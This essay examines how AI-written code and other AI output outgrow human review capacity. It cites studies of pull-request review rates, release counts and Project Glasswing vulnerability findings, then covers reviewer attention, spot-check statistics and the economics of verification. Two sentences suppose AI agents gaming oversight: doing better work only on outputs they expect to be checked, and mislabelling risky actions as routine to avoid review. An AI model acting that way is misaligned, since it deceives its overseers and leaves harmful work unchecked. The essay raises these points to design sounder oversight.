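*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the project adopts them. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The main estimate is that AI accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from chance. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, so most companies would probably gain less.

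Total pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
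| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the company's code fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. But developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem. If the share of faulty changes rose by half and the chance of noticing each fault fell by a third, the revert rate would stay the same. Even at a constant fault rate, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of faults.

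The growth in bug fixes gives some reason for concern. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones from AI-written code. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their data cover how much people reviewed but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

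Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably account for most of it. The review rate for "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

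*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster than core members did, but waited longer than core members for approval of human-only work. Projects may therefore give the least scrutiny to changes from people who know the code least, though the two groups may also submit different types of changes.

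### More code but few extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Under their fitted values, unlimited code with the same human effort would raise output at the next stage by at most about 59%. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%. For that increase, the model predicts a rise in releases of about 9%, close to the measured 10%.

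The fit supports the idea that people limit the later stages, but review is only one of those stages. Teams also have to decide what to build, combine changes and prepare a release. Each release can contain more features than before, which a count of releases doesn't capture. The 30% figure therefore doesn't show whether reviewers rejected bad code or let it through.

The study's evidence on quality is indirect. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

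### Project Glasswing

Security work gives a clearer example of a human bottleneck. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

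According to the update, as quoted by the link blog skybrian-links (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), the model had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software alone and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. If a specialist needed two hours to confirm each flaw, confirmation alone would take about 23 person-years. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counts 1,596 flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers, of which 97, or about 6%, had been fixed.

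Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Maintainers normally have weeks or months to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and they may reasonably postpone minor ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the small number of patches strange and criticises Anthropic for withholding details in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The security company VulnCheck found discrepancies in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates don't reliably show how quickly results came in.

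Even if Anthropic's account is right, faster checking alone would not remove the whole bottleneck. The account groups confirming a flaw, which is checking, with designing a patch and getting users to install it, which are production and coordination.

### Why people check less carefully under load

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase in volume, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approve the rest quickly, but an approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

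When a reviewer's time is fixed, doubling the number of changes can more than triple the number of missed faults. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week for 20 changes, two of them faulty, and catches 63% of the faults by spending 15 minutes on each change. Suppose also that each further 15 minutes would catch 63% of the remaining faults, which implies that seven and a half minutes would catch 39%. If the load doubles to 40 changes with four faults, the reviewer has only seven and a half minutes for each change, and the expected number of missed faults rises from 0.74 to 2.4 a week.

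People may not notice that they are checking work less thoroughly. An opinion piece in Social Europe cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 77% said they review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. The company records that He and colleagues studied show less commenting as AI use grew. The two results cover different people, so they don't contradict each other, but records of what reviewers do are better evidence than reviewers' own accounts. In the survey, 57% of managers also said they had fixed or redone work that a colleague had produced by relying too heavily on AI.

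Better AI can make the problem worse by making errors rarer. Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. If an editor reads 20 AI-written summaries a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, one will come up about every 50 working days. According to an article in Social Europe, attention can be expected to drift in such conditions. Its example is aviation, where pilots' skills declined as automation took over, so US regulators encouraged more manual flying in 2013.

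The piece also describes an experiment in Turkey, where students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that gave answers did worse on a later exam than students who had never used it. Students whose tutor gave only hints did not do worse. The experiment measured learning rather than attention, so it is more relevant to whether junior staff will learn enough to become good checkers.

Developers use planted errors to test automatic checkers. Planted errors can also help human reviewers stay alert, because they keep faults from becoming too rare. Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-ray scans for this reason. The planted errors take up some of the reviewers' time.

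Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, thinks that people should not check AI output at all, because they can't keep up and will end up approving everything. In his view, the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review. The company that He and colleagues studied has moved in that direction. But an organisation that does this still has to know how often its AI reviewers are wrong, and people can find out by checking a sample.

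### What a spot check can find

As with random tests of a program, if a share d of outputs is defective, a random sample of n contains at least one defect with probability

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If 2% of outputs are defective, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one defect, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance.

These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every defect in the sample. A reviewer who catches 70% of defects would see a defect rate of 1.4% instead of 2%. That reviewer has only a 51% chance of finding a defect in a sample of 50, and needs a sample of 213 for a 95% chance.

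The required sample size hardly depends on the number of outputs. A random sample of 149 works as well for a million outputs as for 10,000, so people can keep measuring quality even when they can't review everything. But the result applies only to the mixture they sampled. A team that wants the same assurance for each of 40 agents needs a separate sample of 149 from each, or 5,960 reviews in total. The agents must also be unable to predict which outputs people will check, or they could do better work on those.

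Checking a small sample can reveal that a batch has defects but leaves most of them in place. A sample of 50 from a batch of 1,000 with 20 defects finds one of them on average and leaves 19. A team can remove more by reviewing the whole batch whenever the sample contains a defect. With defects in 2% of outputs, the team would then review about 650 outputs per batch on average, and if it fixed everything it found, about 0.7% of the delivered outputs would still be defective. With defects in 0.1% of outputs, it would review fewer than 100 per batch on average. The rule concentrates review on bad batches without anyone having to identify them in advance.

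### Which work to check first

Checking a random sample of outputs is a good way to measure quality but often a poor way to prevent harm. The benefit of checking one output is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the harm avoided. In the invented example below, every check catches 80% of errors.

| Work | Outputs a week | Share wrong | Harm per error | Time per check | Harm avoided per hour of checking |
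|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafts | 400 | 5% | $20 | 5 minutes | about $10 |
| Code changes that are easy to undo | 100 | 4% | $500 | 20 minutes | $48 |
| Payments to suppliers | 60 | 1% | $8,000 | 10 minutes | $384 |
| Permanent deletion of customer records | 10 | 0.5% | $200,000 | 30 minutes | $1,600 |

Checking everything would take about 82 hours. A team with 15 hours can check every deletion and every payment, which avoids $11,840 of expected harm a week. Spreading those 15 hours evenly over all the work would avoid about $2,500. Deletions and payments have the fewest errors, but they come first because their errors do the most damage.

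Whether an action can be undone affects how much harm a mistake does and when it is best to check. A wrong price on a website might cost $100 an hour until someone notices and $50 to correct, so an error found after three hours costs $350. Finding it after one hour would reduce that to $150, even without a check before publication. For actions like these, monitoring and a quick way to undo them can replace much of the review. A permanent deletion needs to be checked beforehand, because discovering the mistake later doesn't bring the records back.

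The ranking depends on estimates that may be wrong, especially for rare and serious errors. An agent shouldn't classify its own actions, because it could avoid a check by labelling a risky action as routine. Ordinary code can assign the category from facts such as the amount of money involved. Reviewing a small random sample of the low-risk work can then show whether something harmful has ended up there.

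### Who pays for the check

Organisations tend to rank risks by how much they themselves would be harmed. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for the firm. When the harm is spread over many people or the law is weakly enforced, a firm may rationally leave the work unchecked.

The benefits of checking also spread beyond the firm that pays for it, because its tools and discoveries help other firms check their own work. Catalini and colleagues describe the effort v that each firm puts into checking with the equation

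κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, ∂s/∂V is how much the share of checked work rises with the total effort V of all firms, and ϑ is the fraction of the harm that the firm bears itself. Setting ϑ = 1 gives the best level of effort for society. If the cost of effort is v²/2 and ∂s/∂V is constant, a firm that bears 10% of the harm makes 10% of that effort. The equation assumes infinitely many firms, but then no single firm could affect the total and none would make any effort, so it fits a small group better.

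Teams inside one organisation can also have an incentive to leave checks to others. Suppose ten teams use the same code, and a three-hour check would prevent an expected loss of one hour for each team. The team that did the check would spend three hours to save one, so no team has a reason to do it, although together they would save a net seven hours.

The problem persists even when a single check would benefit the person who does it. Suppose whoever checks loses 1, and each person loses 5 if nobody checks. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone acts independently and follows the same strategy, each person checks just often enough that the others gain nothing by changing their behaviour. The chance that nobody checks rises with the number of people, from 4% with two to 17% with ten.

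Blockchains have a related problem called the verifier's dilemma. Computers in these networks are supposed to confirm each other's transactions, but doing so uses computing power that could earn rewards elsewhere. When cheating is very rare, checking is seldom worth the lost rewards, but cheating becomes profitable if nobody checks. One remedy is to plant errors and pay whoever reports them. If a check costs $1 and finding an error pays $20, checkers at least break even on average when 5% or more of items contain an error.

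AI agents face the same incentives only if a check uses up something they are trained to save, such as time or tokens. There is little direct evidence on whether they leave checks to one another for this reason. Errors may more often go unchallenged for a simpler reason, since Wibowo and Polyzos reported that agents able to detect a peer's error often have no instruction to object. A developer can avoid both problems by making one agent responsible for each check and recording whether that agent did it.

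Governments can make firms bear more of the harm through strict liability, mandatory insurance and record-keeping requirements. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to respond by selling AI work with a guarantee, which gives them a reason to check it well. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, quotes Catalini's prediction that the firms that profit will be those able to "underwrite" the risks. This approach works best when someone can trace the harm to a particular output, and less well for small errors spread over many users, who may never find out what went wrong.

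Shared responsibility can also weaken the checks that do happen. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each catches 60% of errors. Together they miss 16%. If each relies on the other, reads less carefully and catches only 30%, together they miss 49%, more than the 40% one careful reviewer would miss. The same could happen when a person approves code that an AI reviewer has already passed. Giving each reviewer different things to check, such as security for one and the original request for the other, removes much of the reason to rely on each other.
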